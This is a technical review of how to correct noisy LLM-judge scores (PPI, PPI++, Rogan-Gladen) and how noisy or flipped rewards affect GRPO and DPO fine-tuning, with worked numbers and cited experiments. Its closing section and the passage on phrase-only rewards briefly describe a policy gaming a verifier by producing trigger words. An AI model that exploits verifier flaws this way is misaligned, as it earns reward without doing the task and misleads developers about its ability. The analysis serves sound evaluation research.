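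Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds in general. PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the best-tuned PPI++ reaches the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve. The proof covers large samples in which the answers to label are chosen at random. The paper's lay summary at ICML 2026 more cautiously describes the calibration approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

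The simulations used 2,000 answers, of which 1% to 10% had human labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

They then used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random tenth of the votes served as labels. J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so both judges were weak. Over 1,000 random splits, the methods produced 90% intervals of very different widths:

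| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---:|
| PPI++ | 27–30 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 points |

The interval around the raw win rate was unreliable. It nearly always contained the human win rate when GPT-5.2 compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the judge's errors happened to cancel out. For some other combinations of judge and models, it never contained the human win rate.

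Chen and colleagues didn't compare these corrections with using the human labels alone. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models, which would give a 90% interval 24 to 26 points wide by the ordinary formula. So although PPI++ was clearly the best of the corrections, with judges this weak it seems to have gained nothing over using the human labels alone.

When a judge gives ratings instead of verdicts, the developer can use the labelled answers to estimate the average human score for each rating, and apply those averages to the unlabelled answers. In simulations with a three-level rating, Chen and colleagues got their narrowest intervals from this approach and from fitting a smooth curve. PPI++ was less precise when the relationship between ratings and human scores was far from a straight line, because it multiplies every rating by the same weight. Rogan-Gladen has no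 direct equivalent for continuous scores.

### When the labels come from other answers

PPI++ loses its advantage when a developer reuses old labels. Suppose people labelled answers from last year's model, which was right 70% of the time, and the new model is right only 50% of the time. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, so it passes 72% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones. With large samples, the methods give these estimates:

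| Method | What has to be the same for the old and new answers | Estimate (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Raw pass rate | Nothing, but the judge's errors have to balance on the new answers | 60% |
| Human labels alone | True accuracy | 70% |
| PPI | The judge's average error (pass rate minus true accuracy) | 58% |
| Conditional calibration | The chance that an accepted answer is right, and that a rejected one is | 62.5% |
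| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 50% |

Conditional calibration applies those two chances to the new verdicts. Here PPI++ with its usual tuning also gives 62.5%. Both methods fail because an accepted answer is less likely to be right when it comes from a weaker model, even if the judge behaves as before. Of the accepted answers, 87.5% were right for the old model and 75% for the new one.

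Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the true accuracy was 50% on the test answers and ranged from 25% to 75% on the calibration set. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. It assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets, which they argue is realistic because developers use the same judge and instructions for both. But a judge can still behave differently on different answers, for instance if it is more lenient with long ones. For such cases, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group's score and combining the results.

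Fiedler shows that PPI++ can use another model's labels without bias if the developer sets λ to 1/J instead of tuning it to reduce noise. The formula is then identical to Rogan-Gladen, and in the example it gives 70 + (60 − 72)/0.6, or 50%. Any method that relies on constant error rates in this way has to divide by J, so it becomes unstable when J is small.

PPI++ requires no assumption about the judge if the developer collects a fresh random sample of labels for each candidate. Rogan-Gladen lets the developer reuse one set of labels for many candidates, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

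### Sharing one calibration set between two candidates

That assumption matters most in comparisons. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both candidates, but a specificity of 0.7 for A and only 0.6 for B, whose wrong answers are more persuasive:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | B's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True accuracy | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Raw pass rate | 66% | 67.5% | +1.5 points |
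| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 62.5% | +2.5 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

As in the earlier example, the lower specificity puts the worse candidate ahead. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens the false lead from 1.5 to 2.5 points. This follows from the formula. When both candidates have the same correction,

corrected difference = raw difference / J

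As long as J is positive, a shared correction doesn't change which candidate comes first. It also doesn't make the comparison more reliable, because it divides both the gap and its standard error by J. If the error rates really are equal, the correction gives a better estimate of the size of the gap, but it doesn't help a developer choose the better candidate.

Fiedler derives how much the correction goes wrong for a candidate whose error rates differ from those in the calibration set:

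bias = [ μ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − μ) × (difference in specificity) ] / J

Here J comes from the calibration set, and each difference is the candidate's rate minus the calibration rate. For B, the bias is (0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.1)/0.6 = 0.075, or 7.5 points. If J were 0.2, the same mismatch would cause a bias of 22.5 points.

In his simulations, one model was truly 5 points better than the other. When the judge's J was 0.3 for the weaker model and 0.6 for the stronger one, the shared Rogan-Gladen correction had a larger bias than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ used separate labels for each model, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time.

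### A reversed order on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler also compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The gold labels came from the benchmark's answer key. A random third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for testing.

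The shared correction used labels from Qwen only, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma a challenger without labels of its own. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Mathematics (true lead +0.3 points) | Biology (true lead +4.8 points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
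| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels, twice as many | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| PPI++, separate labels, twice as many | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind Qwen. The judge rejected about a quarter of Gemma's right answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. The shared correction divided the false deficit by Qwen's J of 0.38, widening it to 33 points. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal. Part of the mismatch may come from the task, since a model can choose the right letter after faulty reasoning, and this procedure counts it as a mistake when the judge rejects that reasoning.

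In biology, PPI++ identified the correct leader but overestimated its lead by about 10 points, and most of its confidence intervals excluded the true value. PPI++ depends mainly on the human labels when the judge is this weak. Fiedler used only one fixed split of the questions, so an unlucky set of labelled questions could explain part of the error.

A bad judge can appear accurate when its errors happen to cancel, as they did on the law questions. Mistral Large's raw scores gave Gemma a lead of 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6. But the same scores overestimated both models' accuracies by about 39 points, giving 72% and 70% when the true figures were 33% and 31%.

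Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each candidate and reporting both values, their difference and the confidence intervals. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference was far from zero. In mathematics the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead that appeared significant. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels between candidates.

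Comparing only J can also miss a difference in error rates, because higher sensitivity can offset lower specificity. On the engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was clearly different for Gemma (0.64) and Qwen (0.80), but the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points on these questions, although its true lead was 1.2 points. A developer should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

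All these checks need labels for every candidate, so sharing labels saves less work. Fiedler suggests that once a developer has established that a judge's error rates are stable across a set of models, the developer can share labels among those models in later evaluations.

### How many labels a judge can save

With unlimited verdicts, the variance of PPI++ is 1 − ρ² times the variance of the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the gold labels and the verdicts. Each label is then worth

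1 / (1 − ρ²), with ρ² = μ(1 − μ)J² / [ s(1 − s) ]

ordinary labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels are as informative as 320 would be without the judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no debiasing method can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

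For right-or-wrong verdicts, the limit follows from the formula for ρ². Take a candidate that is right 90% of the time and a judge whose verdicts match the gold labels 90% of the time. This is a low standard for the judge, since accepting every answer would match the labels just as often. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, each label is worth 1.64 ordinary ones. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting right ones, and each label is worth 1.8. If the judge's agreement rate stays equal to the candidate's accuracy, this best-case value approaches 2 as both approach 100%, but never exceeds it.

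The condition is likely to hold when a developer evaluates a new model that is better than every available judge. It fails when a strong judge grades a much weaker model. If the candidate has an accuracy of 50% and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, each label would be worth 5.3 ordinary ones. A judge that sees a reference answer may also be far more accurate at grading answers than at answering the questions.

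In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings were even smaller than the theoretical limit. A developer evaluating a leading model should therefore not expect a judge to reduce the number of answers that people must label from thousands to dozens.

### Ranking many models with few human votes

When a developer compares many models, PPI can also show which positions in the ranking each one could occupy. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, rank models by win rate, the chance that people prefer a model's answer to that of a randomly chosen rival. Their method works as follows:

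1. The developer collects a judge's verdicts on many pairs of answers, and human votes on a small random part of them.
2. A program uses PPI to estimate every model's win rate, along with how the errors in those estimates vary together.
3. It builds a region that contains all the true win rates at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
4. For each pair of models, it checks whether the two could have equal win rates anywhere in that region. If they couldn't, one model is clearly better.
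5. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models clearly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number clearly worse than it.

The ranks between the two form the model's rank set. With large samples, the probability that every rank set contains its model's true rank is at least the chosen level, whatever errors the judge makes. The method is cautious. For 12 models at the 95% level, two models' estimated win rates have to differ by about 4.6 standard errors before the method counts one as clearly better, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test of a single pair.

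Chatzi and colleagues applied this to 12 models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges. They ran 1,000 trials, each with 6,336 comparisons and human votes on 990 of them. They built the reference ranking from human votes on all 6,336.

GPT-4's verdicts alone produced narrow rank sets that were often wrong. The most likely rank differed from the reference for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding the 990 human votes reduced this to 3 models but widened the sets. Combining the votes with verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus also balanced narrow sets and agreement with the reference better than the votes alone did. Adding GPT-3.5's verdicts did not improve this balance, so even a method that corrects for bias benefits from a better judge.

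The guarantee holds only if the comparisons come from one fixed distribution. Chatzi and colleagues note that the number of human comparisons needed grows roughly with the square of the number of models.

### Labels for search results

Some evaluations score a whole output, while people label its parts. In search, for example, people label each result, but a common measure, Precision@K, is computed for each query as the share of the top K results that are relevant. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapts PPI to this case. A judge estimates the probability that each result is relevant, and a program uses these probabilities to compute the query's expected precision. PPI++ then corrects the average over all queries using the queries that people have labelled.

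A direct calculation would cover every possible combination of relevant documents in a collection of millions. Divekar and Majumder reduce this to the 2ᴷ combinations for the top K results, which is manageable when K is 10 or less. Precision@K is even simpler to calculate, because the expected share of relevant results equals the average of the K probabilities.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, reports tests on ESCI, a collection of shopping searches, with 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 that only a judge had labelled:

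| Method | Standard error of Precision@4 | Cost of the judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 4.45 | none |
| With Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | $79 |
| With Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | $946 |

Measured by variance, 30 labelled queries were worth about 48 with Sonnet as the judge and about 40 with Haiku. The extra precision from Sonnet cost $946 and was equivalent to labelling about 18 more queries, which people might have done for less. Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries gave almost the same standard error as 60,000, so a twentieth of the cost would have been enough.

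The method also helped choose between three versions of a working search system, using 8,400 judge labels and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. It ranked two new versions above the existing one, and a live test with users confirmed the order. The top version raised daily sales by about 4%. The judge's labels alone couldn't separate the three versions, which Divekar attributes to a bias that inflated all the scores similarly. An exactly equal bias wouldn't have changed the differences between scores, so the correction must have supplied some information about how the versions differed. The live test is useful evidence because it measured what users did, but it covers only one ranking, and a random ordering of three versions would be right one time in six.

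## Fine-tuning on rewards with random errors

The corrections above fix a judge's average score, but training uses its individual verdicts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier gives each output a reward of 1 if it judges the output correct and 0 if not. Many of these rewards can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct.

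Random errors are the easiest kind to analyse. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right, not on the output's wording or format or on the question. A policy can't learn to trigger or avoid random errors the way it could learn to exploit a verifier that accepts anything containing a certain phrase.

### GRPO step by step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the algorithm behind most open reasoning models. For each prompt, it does the following:

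1. **Sample.** The policy generates a group of outputs, for example eight.
2. **Score.** The verifier gives each output a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. **Compare.** The program measures how far each reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations. This is the output's advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. **Update.** The program raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

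If the verifier accepts two of eight outputs, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted output has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected output has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Developers often add clipping, which limits how far one update can change an output's probability, and a KL penalty, which discourages large departures from the starting model.

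### Why random errors shrink the signal by J

Let FP be the verifier's false-positive rate (1 − specificity) and FN its false-negative rate (1 − sensitivity). A right output gets an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong one gets FP, so the gap between them is Youden's J:

(1 − FN) − FP = J

With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 0.5.

Suppose a share p of the policy's outputs to a prompt are wrong. After the program subtracts the mean reward, the expected reward is J × p for a right output and −J × (1 − p) for a wrong one. Both are J times what they would be with a perfect verifier. In Dr. GRPO, the expected update therefore has the same direction as it would without noise and is J times as large, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves.

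Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which noise changes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for how the share of wrong outputs changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × [ J / σ(p) ] × p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. J/σ(p) is the expected difference in advantage between a right output and a wrong one. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the policy has to produce both kinds of output for GRPO to compare them. The other appears because a given change in the model's internal scores changes a probability less when that probability is close to 0 or 1.

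Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J is positive, the share of wrong outputs falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change.
- If J is negative, wrong outputs gradually take over.

Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but their equation gives a larger slowdown when the target accuracy is high. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives (J = 0.5), reducing wrong outputs from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and reducing them to 1% takes about five times as many. When nearly all outputs are right, a perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies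 the remaining signal. False negatives remove this amplification by keeping the standard deviation large.

The equation assumes a single prompt in isolation, small updates, no KL penalty, and groups large enough that sampling luck averages out. It also requires the policy to get some outputs right at the start, because GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already produces. The error rates may change during training, but J could then change sign, and a verifier that helped at first could become harmful.

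### A test on code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation. They treated the result of each problem's tests as the true verdict, then flipped verdicts at random at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and they ran every setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

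| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted, but the speed matched the prediction less well. Under the equation, right outputs should disappear more and more slowly as they become rare, but at a J of only −0.1 the model lost nearly all its ability within the 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote longer answers. The training software gave zero reward to answers over the length limit, which would have lowered J further.

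In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives also did more harm than false negatives. The early stages of learning explain this better than the paper's explanation, which is based on the late stages. By the equation, the setting with only false positives should have the advantage in the late stages, yet it did worse. For a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation makes learning about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. However, the results differed by only 1.4 points on 594 problems, so part of the difference may be luck.

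None of the runs lasted long enough to show whether noisy and noise-free training reach the same final accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. A developer with a fixed budget would have got a worse model in every noisy setting than with noise-free training.

### When noise lowers the endpoint

With a KL penalty, noise can lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. By a standard result, the best policy under this objective has

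odds of a right output = starting odds × exp( J / β )

Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time, and fine-tuning with a perfect verifier would raise this to 90% under a given penalty. With the same penalty and a J of 0.5, the best policy is right only 60% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the formula, but El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, accuracy still settles at a strictly lower level when the rewards are noisy.

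Their experiments show how much the loss can vary. They trained small models on mathematics with Dr. GRPO, a KL penalty and a fixed number of epochs, flipping the rewards at known rates:

| Model and test | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30% | 40% | 52.8% | 52.6% | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% | 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 27.4 |
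| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 30% | 40% | 74.3% | 62.2% | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40% | 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 30.7 |

The first two models had the same noise and the same test, but one lost almost no accuracy and the other lost more than half. J alone is therefore not enough to predict the loss. Part of the loss may also come from the training setup, because these runs didn't clip the updates. Gupta and Joshi report that a short follow-up with clipping raised the accuracy of noisy training by about 6 points.

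### Flipping 40% of the rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found far more tolerance of wrong rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO without a KL penalty. PPO is an older method that uses a second model to predict rewards instead of comparing outputs within a group. With 40% of the rewards flipped, J is only 0.2, but the model still rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to 72.02%, against 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% flipped, J is zero and training failed. The 72.02% and 75.85% scores are the highest reached during training, so the winner's curse may have inflated them somewhat.

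Lv and colleagues flipped rewards by question, so every output to an affected question got the wrong reward. They argue that flipping rewards for individual outputs would do less harm. Gupta and Joshi's survey contains evidence against this. They report that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that the best validation reward fell by less than 2 points when up to 15% of groups were flipped, but by 3.0 to 4.7 points when only 10% of individual outputs were flipped.

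GRPO's comparison step may explain this. Suppose all eight outputs to a hard question are wrong. If the verifier flips the rewards for the whole group, all eight outputs get a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update. If it flips each reward independently with a probability of 10%, at least one output has a 57% chance of being rewarded by mistake. If exactly one is, its advantage is 2.65, so training strongly reinforces a wrong answer. Such mistakes favour no particular answer on average, but they add a lot of noise to the updates.

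Flipping whole groups can also be harmful at higher rates. In the same study, when Qwen3 8B was trained to write short programs with 40% of groups flipped, the average peak reward over four runs was 8.3 points lower than without noise (confidence interval 3.0 to 13.7). The runs differed in length and in how often the researchers measured the reward, so some had more chances to reach a high peak.

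Some models also fail at noise levels that others tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of the rewards were flipped. J was still 0.4, so the equation predicts slower learning but no collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's lower tolerance to its weaker reasoning before training. But Llama models don't always tolerate less noise than Qwen models. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, noise that severely harmed a Qwen model's performance barely affected a Llama model.

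MATH-500 may also make the Qwen result look better than it is. When Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B only for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers, it peaked at 70.21%. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. That model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model can improve this much without useful rewards, a high score after noisy training is weak evidence that it learned from the correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about how much contamination, the clipping rule and the model's strength each contribute to the gain from random rewards.

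### The backward correction

A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can correct each reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to a single verdict. El Mansouri and colleagues build on a 2013 method for learning from mislabelled data, as does *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Cai and colleagues call this correction "backward" because it inverts the noise.

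With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, an observed reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6, and an observed reward of 0 becomes (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4.

| Output | Chance of 1.6 | Chance of −0.4 | Average corrected reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 70% | 30% | 1.12 − 0.12 = 1 |
| Wrong | 20% | 80% | 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 |

The averages are exactly what a perfect verifier would give, so the corrected reward is unbiased. Individual rewards are still unreliable. A right output gets −0.4 nearly a third of the time, and the standard deviation of its reward is 0.92, compared with zero for a perfect verifier. As with average scores, the correction increases the noise and the gap by the same factor, so it adds no information.

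If the developer corrects the rewards before GRPO's comparison step, the advantages don't change. In the earlier group of eight with two accepted outputs, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so an accepted output's advantage is (1.6 − 0.1)/0.87, or 1.73 as before. The correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation undoes both by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The developer therefore has to apply the correction after normalisation or use it instead of normalisation.

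El Mansouri and colleagues still subtract the mean but change the divisor. They estimate what the standard deviation would be with a perfect verifier by subtracting the variance due to verifier errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. Dr. GRPO has no divisor, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. If the error rates are the same for all prompts, a developer could get the same effect with uncorrected rewards by multiplying the KL penalty by J, which weakens it, and raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/J.

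### The forward correction

The backward correction needs both error rates, and dividing by J makes the rewards very variable when J is small. Cai and colleagues' forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. It weights each output's contribution to the update by

FN, if the verifier accepts it

FN − 1, if the verifier rejects it

With 30% false negatives, the weights are 0.3 for outputs marked right and −0.7 for outputs marked wrong. A right output then has an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. With 20% false positives, a wrong output has an average weight of 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5, which is −J. On average, the update makes wrong outputs less likely and has no direct effect on right ones. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, right outputs become more likely. The weights must also bypass group normalisation, which would turn them back into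 the ordinary advantages.

Both weights equal the observed reward minus 0.7, the verifier's sensitivity. Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient, so the uncorrected rewards would move the policy in the same direction on average. If forward correction works better in practice, it's probably because of how it interacts with the rest of GRPO, for instance by removing the division by the standard deviation.

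Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training:

1. A fast rule-based checker scores all the outputs.
2. The program sends a random sample of the rejected outputs, about 10%, to a small language-model verifier.
3. It counts how many rejections that verifier overturns and scales the number up to all the rejected outputs.
4. It treats everything the checker accepted as right, and calculates the share of right outputs that the checker missed.
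5. It averages this estimate over recent steps, so that the rate can follow changes in the policy.

Suppose the checker accepts 500 outputs and rejects 500. If the small verifier overturns 10 of 50 sampled rejections, the program estimates 100 false negatives among 600 correct outputs, a rate of about 17%. The estimate will be too high if the small verifier often accepts wrong answers.

### What the corrections achieved

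In tests with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives added at random, Cai and colleagues found that both corrections brought accuracy close to that of training on clean rewards. They then used real verifiers, with these average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals with forward correction |
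|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

"Appeals" means that the small verifier rechecks rejected outputs, and if the verifier overturns a rejection, the policy gets the reward. On its own, this did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, perhaps because the small verifier also rewarded some wrong answers. Using the appeals only to estimate the false-negative rate, and then applying the forward correction, gave small gains over the plain checker for all four models, from 1.4 to 2.4 points.

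The forward correction's gains may not come from knowing the false-negative rate. When Cai and colleagues set the rate in the correction to values between 10% and 30% instead of the true 20%, the results barely changed. This is useful in practice, but it is also what one would expect if the rate is only a constant subtracted from every reward. The backward correction was more sensitive, and accuracy fell when the developer overestimated the error rates.

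In another test, the false negative rate ranged from 5% to 45% depending on the answer's format. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. J was positive for every format, so under the simple theory uncorrected training should have helped. Either the dependence on format or something else in the training setup must have caused the decline.

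El Mansouri and colleagues tried the backward correction with existing reward models, converting their scores to right-or-wrong labels. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training examples and made half of the answers wrong by altering numbers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. Correcting for these errors when training with Dr. GRPO raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. Three other combinations of policy and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. For code, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. Real mistakes may be more convincing than answers with altered numbers, so the true false-positive rates could be higher than estimated.

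Some of the gains may not come from removing noise. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected training under artificial noise of 10% and 20%, but only 65.7% when trained without any noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the original KL penalty was too strong for this model, and the correction helped by making it relatively weaker.

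Their ordinary GRPO results also suggest considerable variation between runs. One comparison method corrects the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which, as shown above, should give the same advantages as no correction. Yet with one reward model it scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for no correction. If chance can produce a 3.7-point gap between equivalent methods, gains of 2 or 3 points from a single comparison are weak evidence.

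Both corrections also assume that errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

### Flipped preference labels

Developers also fine-tune models on human preferences, where each example has two answers and a label for the better one. Labels can be wrong because an annotator misread an answer or clicked carelessly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair it calculates a margin m, which measures how much more the policy has come to favour the preferred answer over the other one than the starting model did, and minimises

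loss(m) = log( 1 + e^(−m) )

The loss falls as the margin m grows. If a share ε of the labels are flipped at random, the expected loss becomes (1 − ε) × loss(m) + ε × loss(−m), because a flipped label rewards the opposite margin. When the true preference is always the same, training on correct labels keeps increasing m. With 20% of labels flipped, the expected loss is instead lowest at m = log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, so the policy still learns the right preference, but less strongly.

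The noise-corrected DPO loss applies the same 2013 method as the backward correction:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss(m) − ε × loss(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss with correct labels. The divisor, 1 − 2ε, is J for a labeller who makes both kinds of mistake at the rate ε. With 20% flips, the corrected loss is 1.33 × loss(m) − 0.33 × loss(−m). Because of the negative term, the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows. A model that trains too long on the same pairs can therefore keep reducing it by memorising the labels, including the flipped ones.

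The formula also assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label, but people probably make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Suppose annotators mislabel 35% of close pairs and 5% of clear ones, and the data contains equal numbers of each. If the developer uses the average rate of 20% for every pair, the corrected loss leaves an effective error rate of 25% on the close pairs and overcorrects the clear ones.

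Results from preference-based reinforcement learning suggest that label errors that depend on features of the examples are a practical concern. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which such errors significantly degraded a leading noise-robust method in some settings, where a method with no explicit correction for noise often did better. A developer would therefore need to check a sample of labels, including pairs that are close in quality and pairs with a clear winner, before assuming that all labels are flipped at the same rate.

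A policy can tolerate some errors in a reward model trained on preferences. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended questions with reward models that identified the preferred answer 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% model had a net win rate only 4 points above the one trained with the 75% model, but about 25 points above the one trained with the 65% model. Besides being less accurate, the 65% model gave most answers scores close to 0.5, so good and bad answers got similar rewards even when it ranked them correctly.

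## Fine-tuning on rewards with systematic errors

The corrections above assume that errors are random. Many real errors are systematic, meaning that their probability depends on some property of the question or output other than whether the output is correct. A checker that rejects fractions but accepts the same values as decimals makes systematic errors, and so does an answer key with a few wrong entries.

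The effect of a systematic error on training depends largely on whether the policy can learn to produce the property that triggers it. If a verifier passes every output that contains a certain word, the false positive is exploitable, because the policy can earn full reward on any question by using the word. If the answer key is wrong for one question in ten, the policy can memorise those wrong answers, but no general habit would earn the same false reward on other questions.

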